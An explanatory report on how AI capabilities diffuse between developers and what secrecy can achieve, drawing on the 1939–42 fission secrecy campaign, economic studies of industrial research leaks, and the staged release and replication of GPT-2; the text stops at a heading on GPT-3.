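# How Quickly Published AI Research Turns into Capabilities Elsewhere, and What That Implies for Secrecy

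## How an AI capability spreads from one developer to another

In artificial intelligence, diffusion is the spread of a capability, or of the means to build it, from the developer that had it first to others. A few companies build the most capable general-purpose models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States and DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in China. When one of them develops a new capability, others usually match it within months or a few years. They catch up this quickly partly because of what economists call knowledge spillovers, in which one organisation benefits from another's research without paying for it. Such spillovers were routine for most of the field's history because AI researchers normally published their methods.

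Leading developers now publish far less about their best models, partly to protect their business and partly because they worry that published methods will help careless or hostile developers build dangerous systems. But keeping a method secret slows only followers who would otherwise have learned it from the paper. It does little to slow those who hired the leader's engineers, copied the outputs of the leader's model, or were about to make the same discovery anyway. Measuring what secrecy achieves therefore requires separating the effect of publication from the effects of these other routes.

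### What goes into a frontier model

A frontier model is among the most capable AI models of its time. It consists of weights, a very large set of numbers. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a program adjusts the weights step by step until the model predicts text well. A second stage trains the model to solve problems, write code and answer usefully. Building such a model takes computing power, data, algorithmic insights and tacit know-how.

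Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations each, according to a company co-founder's post that appears in a Chinese news report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Even training runs well below that figure use thousands of specialised chips for weeks.

The policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026), lists several kinds of training data: collections of several trillion words, examples that people write by hand for important uses, rankings of competing AI answers, and text that other AI models generate.

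Algorithmic insights are techniques or design choices that make AI systems better, or cheaper to train or run. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) sort them by whether they apply to pretraining (a new architecture, a better way to clean data), later training (learning from human ratings), or the finished model (methods that make it run faster or reason better). They cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, which is a gain of a little under threefold a year. Developers' training compute also grew about fivefold a year, so effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms, grew roughly fifteenfold a year.

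Tacit know-how is skill that people pick up by doing the work and do not write down. An engineer who has trained large models can often tell whether a run is failing because of bad data, a bug or a broken chip, and knows which of many plausible improvements are worth an expensive test.

Of these inputs, papers convey algorithmic insights best. Toner notes that an algorithmic secret may be only a sentence long. A paper can also describe a dataset, though the reader still has to reassemble it, and can pass on some know-how if its authors share many of their settings and failed attempts. A paper can't supply chips, but it can reduce the number a follower needs.

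The size of that reduction depends on who reads the paper, because many algorithmic insights help mainly at large scale. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) illustrates this with made-up numbers. "Mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of the model for each piece of text, might make training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations and 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵. On those figures, a university group training at the smaller scale would gain 10% in efficiency from the published method, while a rich company training at the larger scale would gain as much as if it had quadrupled its chips. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues similarly argue that stolen training recipes are of little use to a thief who lacks compute, data and engineers, unless the thief can sell them to somebody who has all three.

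### The routes of diffusion

Much of the usual classification of routes comes from *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Ben Cottier's Rethink Priorities study of the models that followed OpenAI's GPT-3. The list below adds the less open routes.

- Open publication: the developer makes its method, code or weights public. Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, in a paper of 2017.
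- Replication: a follower rebuilds a known system from scratch to match its performance, as Meta did with OPT-175B, its 2022 counterpart to GPT-3.
- Incremental research: a follower alters an existing method somewhat and gets a comparable or better result. Google's sister company DeepMind did this with Gopher, a larger model of GPT-3's kind.
- Multiple discovery: two groups reach the same result independently. Anthropic (2026), in a joint statement with OpenAI, reported that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet. (The statement does not specify whether they found the same ones.)
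- Staff moves: employees take what they know to a new employer. Several of the people who built GPT-3 at OpenAI left to found Anthropic.
- Distillation: a follower trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic accused three Chinese firms of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its models for this purpose, as Toner told the Senate.
- Theft: an outsider or an employee takes secrets without permission. Toner's examples include a hacker who got into OpenAI's internal communication channels in 2023 and extracted information about how the company develops its technology.

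Real projects mix these routes. A replication may start from one company's paper, use another's public code and depend on engineers who used to work for a third. Distillation is never a complete route by itself. Toner explains that it supplies training data and lets a follower shorten or skip some stages of the work, but cannot copy a model outright.

The evidence is also much better for some routes than for others. Publication and replication produce dated papers with named authors, while competent thieves leave no trace and a new employee's contribution is rarely recorded. Cottier's 2022 study set aside leaks and espionage because they did not seem to have played a part so far, but by 2026 Toner could cite a criminal conviction for taking Google's AI secrets. There is some statistical evidence for staff moves. *AI Spillover is Different* (2025) reports that employees who change jobs carry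 AI know-how between US listed companies, and that this contributes to productivity gains. The sample excluded OpenAI and Anthropic, which were both private at the time, so the study is better evidence that this route exists than of how much know-how spreads this way among frontier developers.

### What a developer can withhold

A developer can decide separately whether to reveal that something works, publish the method, release the code and weights, and give others access to the finished model.

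News that a capability exists shows rivals that it is possible, even without technical details. They then know where to look, and their researchers can use the news to argue for a budget. Published measurements can also help rivals. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Pretraining loss is a score for how badly a model predicts text (lower is better). He acknowledged that this gives competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand" but judged shared safety measures more urgent. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, responded with his own company's curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and remarked that labs rarely share such data.

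The method includes the architecture, the sequence of training steps and the exact settings. Rethink Priorities estimates that a full list of settings saves someone replicating a GPT-3-like model about 8% of the compute cost, with a 90% interval of 1% to 20%. A developer that hides its method may still reveal part of it by selling the product. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that outsiders can infer some of an architecture from a model's outputs and response times. Outsiders can easily see that a model reasons at length before it answers, but not which subtle tricks were used to train it.

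Code saves a follower from having to turn a description into a working program, and weights save nearly all the work, because anyone who has them can run and modify the model without training one. Developers therefore distinguish open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, from closed models, which users can reach only through the developer. In deciding what to guard, a leader should consider a difference described by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues. Stolen weights give the thief one model that is ready to use, while a stolen insight takes work to apply but can improve every model the thief trains afterwards. An insight is also easier to carry off, because a person can pass it on in conversation and a leading model's weights fill several terabytes.

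Fourth, a developer can keep a model in-house, give selected users access, or sell access to everyone. Selling access doesn't give customers the weights, but it does give them the outputs needed for distillation.

In practice, developers make these choices separately. In the summer of 2025 OpenAI announced a model that had performed at gold-medal level in the world's most prestigious mathematics competition. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) noted that OpenAI planned to keep the model unreleased for months, so rivals learned only of the result. The cryptography announcement of December 2026 revealed even less. Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that the weaknesses exist, but restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They also said they were strengthening safeguards so that their models do not help anyone develop new attacks of this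 kind. That precaution makes sense because withholding a method does little good if a customer can ask the model to rediscover it.

### Lag and counterfactual delay

The lag is the time between the leader reaching a measured capability and a follower reaching the same one, so it can be computed from two dates. The counterfactual delay is how much later the follower would have reached that capability if the leader had not published. It can't be computed from recorded dates alone, because no one can observe when the follower would have succeeded without the publication.

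A follower's lag behind the leader doesn't show how much time publication saved it. Suppose a leader publishes its method the day it finishes a system, and two followers match the system 8 months later. The first follower's engineers already had a similar idea and would have needed 11 months without the paper, so publication saved them 3 months. The second, a university group, would have needed 36 months, so publication saved it 28.

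"Had the leader not published" is also ambiguous, because the leader could have hidden only the method or also the news that it worked. Suppose the first follower took 8 months, but would have needed 9 with the news alone and 11 with complete silence. Then the method saved it one month and the news saved it two. Announcing the result but keeping the method secret would have delayed this follower by only one month.

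Nobody can observe when rivals would have developed a capability without the published research, so this has to be estimated from whether they had similar projects under way, whether the result surprised them, and what they still lacked. Secrecy can delay others only until someone else publishes the same discovery. If a second group would have done so five months later, the first group's silence can delay others by at most five months. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat this as part of an insight's "shelf life", which they think ranges from weeks to years.

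### Why the dates mislead

Lags are easier to measure than counterfactual delays, but developers finish a model on one date and release it on another, and outsiders often know only the second. The two ways of counting are related by simple arithmetic:

lag by release = lag by completion + follower's holding time − leader's holding time

If a leader finishes a system in January and releases it in July, and a follower finishes its own in October and releases it in November, the follower is nine months behind in capability but four months behind in public release. The four-month gap is the nine-month capability gap plus the follower's one-month release delay, minus the leader's six-month delay.

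How far DeepMind's Gopher trailed OpenAI's GPT-3 depends on which dates are compared. DeepMind's documentation dates Gopher to December 2020, but the paper came out in December 2021. Those dates are 7 and 19 months after GPT-3's publication in May 2020. A Rethink Priorities study uses the 7-month figure, which compares Gopher's completion with GPT-3's publication. The study also estimates that OpenAI could have published GPT-3 four months sooner than it did, so the gap between the two models' completion dates was probably 11 months or more.

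The problem has become more pressing. Anthropic's charts of December 2026 include unreleased internal models from August, September and November, and 机器之心 reports that the November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the company's strongest public model. A rival that matched Fable 5.2 at that point would still have been behind Anthropic's November model. Models also improve faster now, so a dating error of a few months hides more progress. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) plotted OpenAI's loss figures by release date, leaving its unreleased model out of the trend, and found that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. At that rate, a three-month dating error covers as much progress as a 21-month error did before.

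A lag also depends on which benchmark, or test, is used to compare follower and leader, and on how close their scores must be to count as a tie. Rethink Priorities counts Meta's OPT-175B as equal to GPT-3 although it scored about 2% worse on average over 14 benchmarks, and describes its 2% threshold as somewhat arbitrary. With a 1% threshold, OPT-175B would not have qualified and the lag would have been longer. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* depends less on any one test because it combines many benchmarks into a single scale, but one number can still hide the fact that a follower is level in mathematics and well behind in programming. OpenAI measured its pretraining loss on its own code. Kaplan stresses that this loss does not depend on the second stage of training, where models learn much of what users pay for, so two companies could tie on loss and sell products of quite different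 ability.

Some followers could have matched the leader but did not try. Rethink Priorities judges that, before GPT-3, Google and DeepMind already had the engineers, data and chips to build such a model and lacked only the insight that it would be so useful. Other developers prefer a somewhat different model to a faithful copy, because it suits their customers better or earns more attention. In these cases, a long lag is weak evidence that the work was hard. If a follower matches the leader privately and never announces it, researchers cannot measure the lag.

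## Secrecy before AI: nuclear fission from 1939 to 1942, and how fast industrial research leaks

In early 1939 a handful of physicists tried, without any government order, to keep the first measurements of nuclear fission out of the journals because they feared that Germany would use them to build a bomb. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, later published a case study by Katja Grace of the campaign's leader, Leo Szilard, to look for lessons for people who worry about AI. MIRI's *New report* (2015) gives her conclusion that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project in expectation, but that Germany ended up so far behind for unrelated reasons that this may not have mattered much.

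### Szilard's campaign of 1939

Fission is the splitting of a heavy atomic nucleus, such as uranium's, after a neutron hits it. If each split releases enough new neutrons, they split more nuclei, and the resulting chain reaction can drive a reactor or a bomb. Szilard, a Hungarian refugee, began looking for a chain reaction in 1933, years before anyone knew of an element that would sustain one. He patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he suggested that nuclear physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other. The historian Spencer Weart writes in *Scientists with a secret* (1976) that Britain's leading physicists thought Szilard's chain reaction was unworkable and found the idea of scientific secrecy alien.

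In January 1939 Szilard, by then in New York, learned that chemists in Germany had split uranium. Nobody yet knew whether fission released neutrons, and Szilard wanted any evidence that it did kept from the Germans. A colleague took the proposal to Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, who answered "Nuts!" In his reminiscences, *America 1938 through November 1940*, Szilard recalled that Fermi put the chance of a chain reaction at about ten per cent and saw no reason to act on it. Szilard thought the cautious course was to assume it would work.

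On 2 February 1939, Leo Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whose Paris laboratory was the most likely to be first to detect neutrons from fission. He warned that if fission released neutrons, a chain reaction could lead to extremely dangerous bombs, and that physicists might have to keep the subject out of print. He invited Joliot-Curie's opinion on secrecy, said the Americans had not yet agreed on anything, and promised to cable if they did. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Paris, mentioning his work on fission but not secrecy. No cable had come by mid-March, when the French group reported in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons.

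Two teams at Columbia had independently made the same discovery and sent papers to the *Physical Review*, but had just asked the journal to hold them. Fermi now thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard replied that the number of neutrons per fission, which determines whether a chain reaction is possible, was still unpublished. He also argued that if the Americans stayed silent, they would have the French results while the French lacked theirs, so Joliot-Curie would have to agree to secrecy too.

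Szilard's friends cabled Paris with a detailed plan. Authors would still send papers to journals, to fix the date of discovery, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists promised support, a group in Washington agreed to hold back its papers, and even Niels Bohr went along, though he doubted that the plan could work.

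Joliot-Curie refused. He disliked secrecy on principle, and his group doubted that every laboratory would keep to a pact that seemed to come from two refugees only loosely attached to Columbia. If others published first, the French could lose credit and money for their work on nuclear power. They expected private manuscripts to reach Germany anyway.

Misunderstandings made the refusal easier. An American news service had reported that the Washington group had already seen neutrons from uranium, so the French thought the secret was out. The group had actually seen a harmless side effect of fission. George Pegram, the head of physics at Columbia, decided to publish partly because a physicist in Illinois already knew the results, not realizing that Szilard had shared them in confidence.

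The French followed with a paper in *Nature* on 22 April that estimated three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). Within weeks physicists in Britain and Germany had alerted their governments, and Weart credits the paper with setting off official research programmes in both countries and perhaps in the Soviet Union.

Columbia already had the basic finding, so Joliot-Curie's agreement alone would hardly have delayed those programmes. If the French and Columbia groups had both kept silent, the delay might have been longer, because few laboratories had the equipment and the interest to repeat the experiment. But German and Soviet physicists were working out for themselves, between mid-1939 and early 1940, that a reactor was possible, so a delay of months is more plausible than one of years.

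### The American silence of 1940

Scientists in France, Germany and Britain stopped publishing on fission after war broke out in September 1939. Their colleagues in neutral countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, kept publishing, and Szilard began trying to hold back American papers one at a time. In February 1940 he sent the *Physical Review* a paper on how to build a reactor from uranium and graphite, and asked the editor not to print it. He and Albert Einstein also let the government know that the paper would appear unless Washington acted. In April he persuaded a graduate student, Herbert Anderson, to hold back a thesis already in proof.

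That spring Anderson and Fermi measured how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons. Szilard asked Fermi to keep the result private. Fermi lost his temper, but Pegram sided with Szilard this time, and the result stayed unpublished. In May a Princeton physicist, Louis Turner, sent Szilard a paper predicting that a reactor would produce a new fissionable element, later named plutonium. Turner agreed to delay publication.

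These piecemeal efforts did not keep all sensitive work out of print. In June two Berkeley physicists, who had not seen the connection with fission, published the first step of the process Turner had described. Protests from British and American scientists helped Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin set up a more systematic review. Journal editors sent him papers on fission, his committee cleared the harmless ones for printing, and the sensitive ones went only to a limited number of researchers. Breit promised authors that their work would eventually appear with its original date. Szilard had earlier proposed extra pay for young physicists to compensate them for giving up papers their careers depended on.

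Within a few weeks the committee controlled all American publication on fission, more than a year before the United States entered the war. Researchers in California discovered plutonium in December 1940, but the details were not published until after the war, according to a 2021 review in Inference of Alex Wellerstein's history of nuclear secrecy.

### The graphite number and the German reactor

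The strongest claim that this secrecy mattered concerns Anderson and Fermi's measurement of how readily carbon absorbs neutrons. Neutrons leave a splitting nucleus too fast to split ordinary uranium efficiently, so a reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons while absorbing very few of them. The practical candidates were graphite, a form of carbon, and heavy water, which is extremely scarce. Fermi's result favoured graphite. German physicists later measured carbon, concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons, and committed to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart suggests that publishing Fermi's result "might conceivably" have changed the course of the war.

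Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024) reexamined the wartime reports in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* and reached a different conclusion, based on how the measurement worked.

In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen put a neutron source inside a sphere of graphite bricks from the German company Siemens and measured how far the neutrons spread before the graphite absorbed them. From that distance, L, they calculated the absorption:

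absorption = 1 / (3 × N² × scattering × L²)

N is the number of atoms in a given volume, and "scattering" measures how readily carbon deflects neutrons. Bothe took the scattering value from earlier work, and it was about a fifth too low, so his absorption figure was about a fifth too high. He got 9.2 millibarns (physicists express such probabilities in this unit). He then burned some of the graphite, measured the absorption of the ash and subtracted it to account for impurities. That left 7.5 millibarns for pure carbon, give or take 1, and a colleague had calculated that a reactor could tolerate at most 7.8.

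The modern figure for pure carbon is about 3.2 millibarns. Much of the excess came from boron, an impurity that absorbs neutrons very strongly. Part of the boron escapes when graphite burns, so the ash contained too little of it and Bothe attributed the absorption to the carbon. Nobody understood this fully until the 1950s. Fermi ran the same ash test within two weeks of Bothe and was also puzzled to find less than half the absorption he expected. His withheld figure of 3.0 was close to the modern one partly by luck, since a repeat in 1942 gave 4.9.

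The two countries differed much more in their graphite than in their physics. Park and colleagues recalculated the wartime measurements with modern values:

| Material | Absorption (millibarns) | Impurities, as parts per million of boron |
|---|---|---|
| Siemens graphite, Germany | 7.7 | 6.6 |
| Ordinary commercial graphite, US | 5.5 | 3.4 |
| Graphite from the purest Pennsylvania coke, US | 4.5 | 1.9 |
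| The same coke with extra purification, US | 4.1 | 1.4 |
| Pure carbon | 3.2 | none |

American manufacturers made their graphite from petroleum coke, a residue of oil refining. In the winter of 1941–42 physicists found a supplier whose coke was unusually pure. The government then put graphite for the project ahead of all other war orders, and Fermi had a working reactor by December 1942. Siemens had imported American coke until January 1940 and afterwards had to use worse material.

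German scientists also learned of the boron without Fermi's help. Wilhelm Hanle at Göttingen reported it in April 1941. When the German Army reviewed the project in February 1942, it knew that boron had contaminated Bothe's sample, but judged that purer carbon was practically impossible to make. Steelmakers badly needed coke, and the Army wanted only projects that would produce results soon.

If the *Physical Review* had printed Fermi's number in 1940, Bothe would have had good reason to suspect his graphite, because the number matched a theoretical prediction of 3 millibarns that Werner Heisenberg had already made. The Germans might have started looking for better material a year earlier, while the Army was still interested. A Siemens manager claimed after the war that the company could have supplied a small quantity of purer graphite in 1940, but a reactor needed hundreds of tons, and publishing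 the number would not have provided them. The secret probably caused Germany some months of confusion, and it is hard to show that it did more. In any case, Nazi officials and scientists expected to win the war before anyone could finish a bomb. Physics Today's *The elusive truth of Farm Hall* credits that explanation to the historian Mark Walker and reports that historians generally read the secretly recorded conversations of captured German physicists as confirming it.

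Anderson and Fermi's measurement of how readily carbon absorbs neutrons might have mattered more in Moscow. The Soviet physicist Igor Kurchatov told a conference in 1940 that a reactor might use carbon if carbon turned out to absorb few enough neutrons, according to *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory* (Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina, 2025). But the German invasion interrupted Soviet work the following summer, so even if Soviet physicists had learned the answer earlier, they might not have used it for a while.

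### What Flyorov noticed

The secrecy also made Georgy Flyorov suspicious. Flyorov, a young Soviet physicist who had published on fission in 1940, looked through foreign journals during the war for new work on the subject, found none, and inferred that other countries were secretly building a bomb. The encyclopedia entry *Flerov, Georgii Nikolaevich* records that he wrote to Kurchatov and other officials in 1941 and 1942. He finally wrote to Stalin, in a letter that Linda Hall Library, an American science library, describes as urging a Soviet bomb programme.

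In September 1942 the Soviet leadership ordered the Academy of Sciences to resume uranium research and to report on whether a bomb was possible. Stalin had better information than Flyorov could give him. Högselius and Klüppelberg, in *Bomb Geographies*, date the first intelligence reports of a large British and American effort to shortly after June 1941. The Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, says both the scientists' appeals and the spies' reports prompted the decision, and describes the first programme as small. Kurchatov, who led it, was soon pleading for more support.

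Flyorov could make his inference only because American physicists had published regularly on fission and then stopped. He could tell from the silence that somebody considered the work important, which is a weak form of proof of possibility, but he couldn't tell which reactor design worked or how far anyone had got. He also thought the Germans were building a bomb. German journals had gone as quiet as American ones, but Germany had nothing comparable to the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme.

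A developer that wants to hide a particular advance therefore does better with a rule that covers a whole area of research than by suddenly publishing nothing about one result. Breit's committee let harmless papers through, but the field it censored was so narrow that a specialist could notice that papers were missing.

### How fast industrial research leaks

Wartime physics is a single, rather unusual case. Ordinary companies resemble AI developers more closely in some ways, and economists' studies of them give a rough base rate for how long a firm can keep a secret.

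The economist Edwin Mansfield asked 100 American firms how soon rivals learned about their new technology, and published the answers in *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985). Rivals typically knew of a decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months, so they would hear of a three-year project by about its halfway point. They had details of how the finished product or process worked within about a year. The information leaked through suppliers, customers, patents, job changes, talk among engineers and taking products apart, and the main channels varied by industry. Mansfield relied on firms' own reports, and he measured when rivals got information, which can be long before they are able to use it.

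*How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* (Adams, Clemmons and Stephan, 2006) instead measured how long firms took to use each other's work, based on the most common delay between a piece of work and later citations to it. The delay was 3.3 years for scientific papers and 4.8 years for technology at the same companies. These figures are longer than Mansfield's because someone must learn of an idea, build on it and write up the result before a citation appears. Publication is one plausible reason why science spread faster, though science and technology differ in other ways too.

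Knowing that research leaks doesn't settle whether a leak harms the firm that did the work. Nicholas Bloom, Mark Schankerman and John Van Reenen separated two effects in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, their 2013 study of more than 700 American companies from 1981 to 2001. Research by a technologically similar company can help a firm by giving it ideas, while research by a company selling similar products can take away its customers. For each firm they added up the research of all other firms, weighted by closeness:

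knowledge available to a firm = sum over other firms of (technological closeness × accumulated research spending)

They measured technological closeness by how much two firms' patent categories overlapped. To measure competition, they used a second sum, weighted by how much the firms' markets overlapped. The two measures often differ. IBM and Intel, for example, worked on similar technology but mostly sold different products. They also used changes in research tax credits to separate the effect of research spending from other causes.

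Both effects were present, and the knowledge effect was larger. An extra dollar of research returned about 55% to society and about 21% to the firm that spent it. Frontier AI developers are close in both senses, since they use similar methods and sell similar products. A method that one of them publishes is therefore likely to help its competitors.

Companies seem to respond to leaks of their research. In *Knowledge Spillovers and Corporate Investment in Scientific Research* (2021), Ashish Arora, Sharon Belenzon and Lia Sheer linked about 800,000 scientific publications by companies between 1980 and 2015 to the patents that cited them. They treated a citation as a sign that the patent's owner was using the research. Companies produced more research when they used it themselves and less when rivals did. Because the study measures research by counting publications, a company that stopped letting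 its scientists publish would look much like one that had closed its laboratory.

The clearest evidence on enforced secrecy comes from the Second World War, when the US patent office put secrecy orders on more than 11,000 patent applications in fields such as radar, electronics and synthetic materials. An order stopped the inventor from disclosing the invention or applying for a patent abroad, and the government lifted nearly all of them when the war ended. Daniel Gross's *The Consequences of Invention Secrecy* (2019) compared these inventions with similar ones that received no order. Secrecy kept the technology out of public view, but it also reduced later inventions that built on the hidden ones, and probably delayed or limited their commercial use. The study can't show how much sooner Germany or Japan would have used the inventions without secrecy, so it is better evidence of secrecy's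 drawbacks than of its military benefit.

### What carries over to AI

Toby Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, advises readers to treat this history as another traveller's account of a nearby country, not as a map.

One difference is that keeping AI research secret would require many more people to agree. In early 1939 only two laboratories were doing the decisive experiment, and nearly every important American physics paper went through one editor, yet a single refusal was enough to defeat the plan. AI has far more researchers, and they can post papers online without an editor's approval. The comparison is closer for methods that help only in very large training runs, because the few companies that can afford such runs could withhold a method for a time.

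Both fields require materials as well as knowledge. A German physicist with Fermi's number would still have lacked pure graphite, just as an AI researcher with a leading company's training recipe may lack chips. But a spy could not steal a working reactor the way a thief can steal a model's weights, and reactors had no equivalent of distillation.

AI staff move between rivals more freely than wartime physicists did. An engineer at one AI company can join a competitor next month, whereas Fermi's colleagues were not going to take jobs in Germany. Mansfield's estimate of about a year is therefore a better first guess than the fission case for how long a company's technical details stay private. However, the estimate dates from the 1980s, and a year is a long time in AI, where a leading model can be out of date within months.

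Rivals probably learn less from silence in AI than they did in fission research, because customers can see what a new model does whether or not its developer publishes. A routine delay, such as Google DeepMind's embargo on strategically important papers, is also less obvious than the sudden halt in fission papers that Flyorov noticed.

The physicists had a common enemy, and Breit's committee passed sensitive papers to American researchers who needed them. AI companies that keep results to themselves are usually hiding them from each other, so each may have to repeat work another has already done.

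## GPT-2 and GPT-3: published methods and costly replication, 2019 to 2022

OpenAI published papers on two language models, GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-3 in 2020, and at first kept the full weights of both to itself. Within six months, anyone could download a model nearly equal to GPT-2, even though OpenAI had not finished releasing its own. It took 23 months for Meta to share a model roughly equal to GPT-3, and it did so only with researchers whose applications it approved. The method was published in both cases, but most groups that wanted to replicate GPT-3 lacked the computing power and people who knew how to use it.

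### OpenAI releases GPT-2 in stages

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications*. The model had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, and had learned to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. Given a few lines, it could often continue them coherently for a page. OpenAI released a technical paper, a version of the model less than a tenth the size, and code for generating text. It withheld the dataset, the training code and the full model's weights because it feared that people would use them to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse.

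OpenAI called this an experiment and admitted it was not sure the decision was right. It knew that some researchers could rebuild the model, but hoped to reduce how many did so at first and to give the field time to discuss what to publish.

For his 2022 Oxford thesis, *Artefacts of Intelligence*, Toby Shevlane interviewed people on several sides of the episode. OpenAI staff told him the decision was partly symbolic, since they wanted AI researchers to practise holding things back before models became more dangerous. They also felt hurried, because in January 2019 Google researchers had described a related design and mentioned that it might one day write realistic, long articles. If Google had released such a model in the usual way, OpenAI would have had little left to withhold.

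OpenAI released a version with 124 million parameters in February. In May it turned this partial release into a "staged release", in which it would publish larger versions one at a time and watch for misuse in between. It released a version with 355 million parameters that month, one with 774 million in August and the full model in November.

### The students who rebuilt it

Other groups were already building similar models. In late May a team from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, presented Grover, a model similar to GPT-2 that generated fake news. They had built it in about two months to study how to detect such text. The team held back its largest version, as OpenAI had, but posted the training code and sent the model to researchers who asked by email. The lead author, Rowan Zellers, told Shevlane that he vetted them by googling their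 names.

In June, Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich, announced that he had rebuilt the full GPT-2 and planned to release it. He had spent about 200 hours on it and used about $43,000 worth of free computing from Google. He had never worked with this kind of model, and thought the code OpenAI published was "basically 80% of what you need". OpenAI's head of policy, Jack Clark, called him to explain the possible misuses but did not quite persuade him. A researcher at MIRI then argued that the model itself would do little harm, but that AI labs needed a norm of letting one another take their time. Leahy changed his mind and kept the weights private.

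Leahy had overestimated his copy. He conceded in *Addendum: Evaluation of My Model* that it performed significantly worse than the original, although most technical details were identical. Zellers thought Leahy had used too little data and probably missed some training settings. Someone with a published design and enough chips may therefore still fail to produce a working copy.

Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, replicated GPT-2 in August 2019 and put their weights online. They had no previous experience of language modelling. *OpenGPT-2* describes how they and their colleagues adapted Grover's code to GPT-2's training task, changing few of its settings. OpenAI had not released its dataset but had said it consisted of web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The students collected such links themselves, extracted the text, and removed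 Wikipedia pages, near-duplicates and very short documents. They couldn't tell whether their filters matched OpenAI's, and OpenAI's researchers did not answer their questions. On most tests their model still predicted text better than OpenAI's 774-million-parameter version and only slightly worse than the full GPT-2.

One training run cost about $50,000 at cloud prices, and Google donated the computing. The whole project used about ten times as much computing, because the students trained ten models with different approaches, of which the first was the best. Gokaslan told Shevlane that someone willing to wait more than a month could probably have trained one for under $10,000.

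Google had a commercial reason to be generous. Engineers have to write a large model's code for a particular type of chip, so every copy of GPT-2 that ran on Google's chips made them more attractive to the next customer. NVIDIA, the rival chipmaker, responded that August with Megatron, a model of 8.3 billion parameters. It kept the weights and published only the training code, the part that helps sell chips. Gokaslan said that a high-school student with that code and enough money could train a model like GPT-2. A leading developer that withholds a model therefore has to account for suppliers who profit when others rebuild it.

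In September, the software company Salesforce released the weights of CTRL, a model slightly larger than GPT-2, and the Grover team then published the largest version of its model. OpenAI released the full GPT-2 in November. One of its senior staff admitted to Shevlane that it did so partly because similar models existed.

### What OpenAI gained by waiting

Shevlane estimates that the staged release kept malicious actors from getting a model comparable to the full GPT-2 for about four to seven months. This delayed access to weights, but the method had been public since February. OpenAI reported in August that it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Several of them chose not to release their models.

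*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) defended the delay on OpenAI's behalf, arguing that it gave the lab time to study each size before releasing the next and gave the public time to grow more sceptical of what it reads. Four outside institutions tested the unreleased models. OpenAI also monitored forums where people organise disinformation and found some talk of misuse, mostly from people who understood little of the technology, but no serious attempts. These results helped it decide when to end the delay. OpenAI reported in November that people surveyed by one partner, Cornell University, gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the half-size version, so releasing the full model added little risk.

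Many academic language researchers disliked the policy from the start. Howard (2019) reports in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* that some argued GPT-2 was nothing special and OpenAI wanted publicity. Hugh Zhang made a more careful case in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019). He accepted secrecy for technologies that destroy things physically, but thought that tools for deception lose most of their power once everyone knows about them, as happened with Photoshop. He also expected others to replicate any such discovery within years, if not months. The Gradient also published a reply, *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, which objected that faking media was easier than ever and that people depended more than ever on social media for the truth.

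In MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), Cohen argued that withholding GPT-2 slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed replication, because models like it were the best tools for detecting their own output. Clark replied that the field would one day need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was creating one.

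The critics were right about how easy GPT-2 was to rebuild, and Solaiman and colleagues largely conceded this. They wrote that secrecy was no longer a valid strategy once OpenAI had described the model and released a smaller version. The monitoring results are equally consistent with the delay having prevented misuse and with there having been little misuse to prevent. OpenAI also admitted that it could not see what governments and skilled criminals were doing. Clark's argument has held up better, because over the following year Google, Microsoft and Facebook all withheld models on grounds of risk, which had been unusual before.

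The cost of replication also falls over time. In *GPT-2 five years later*, Willison (2024) reports that a developer could train a model of GPT-2's class for around $20 by 2024. Even if that figure refers to one of the smaller versions, cost no longer prevents others from replicating models of this class.

### Who matched GPT-3, and when

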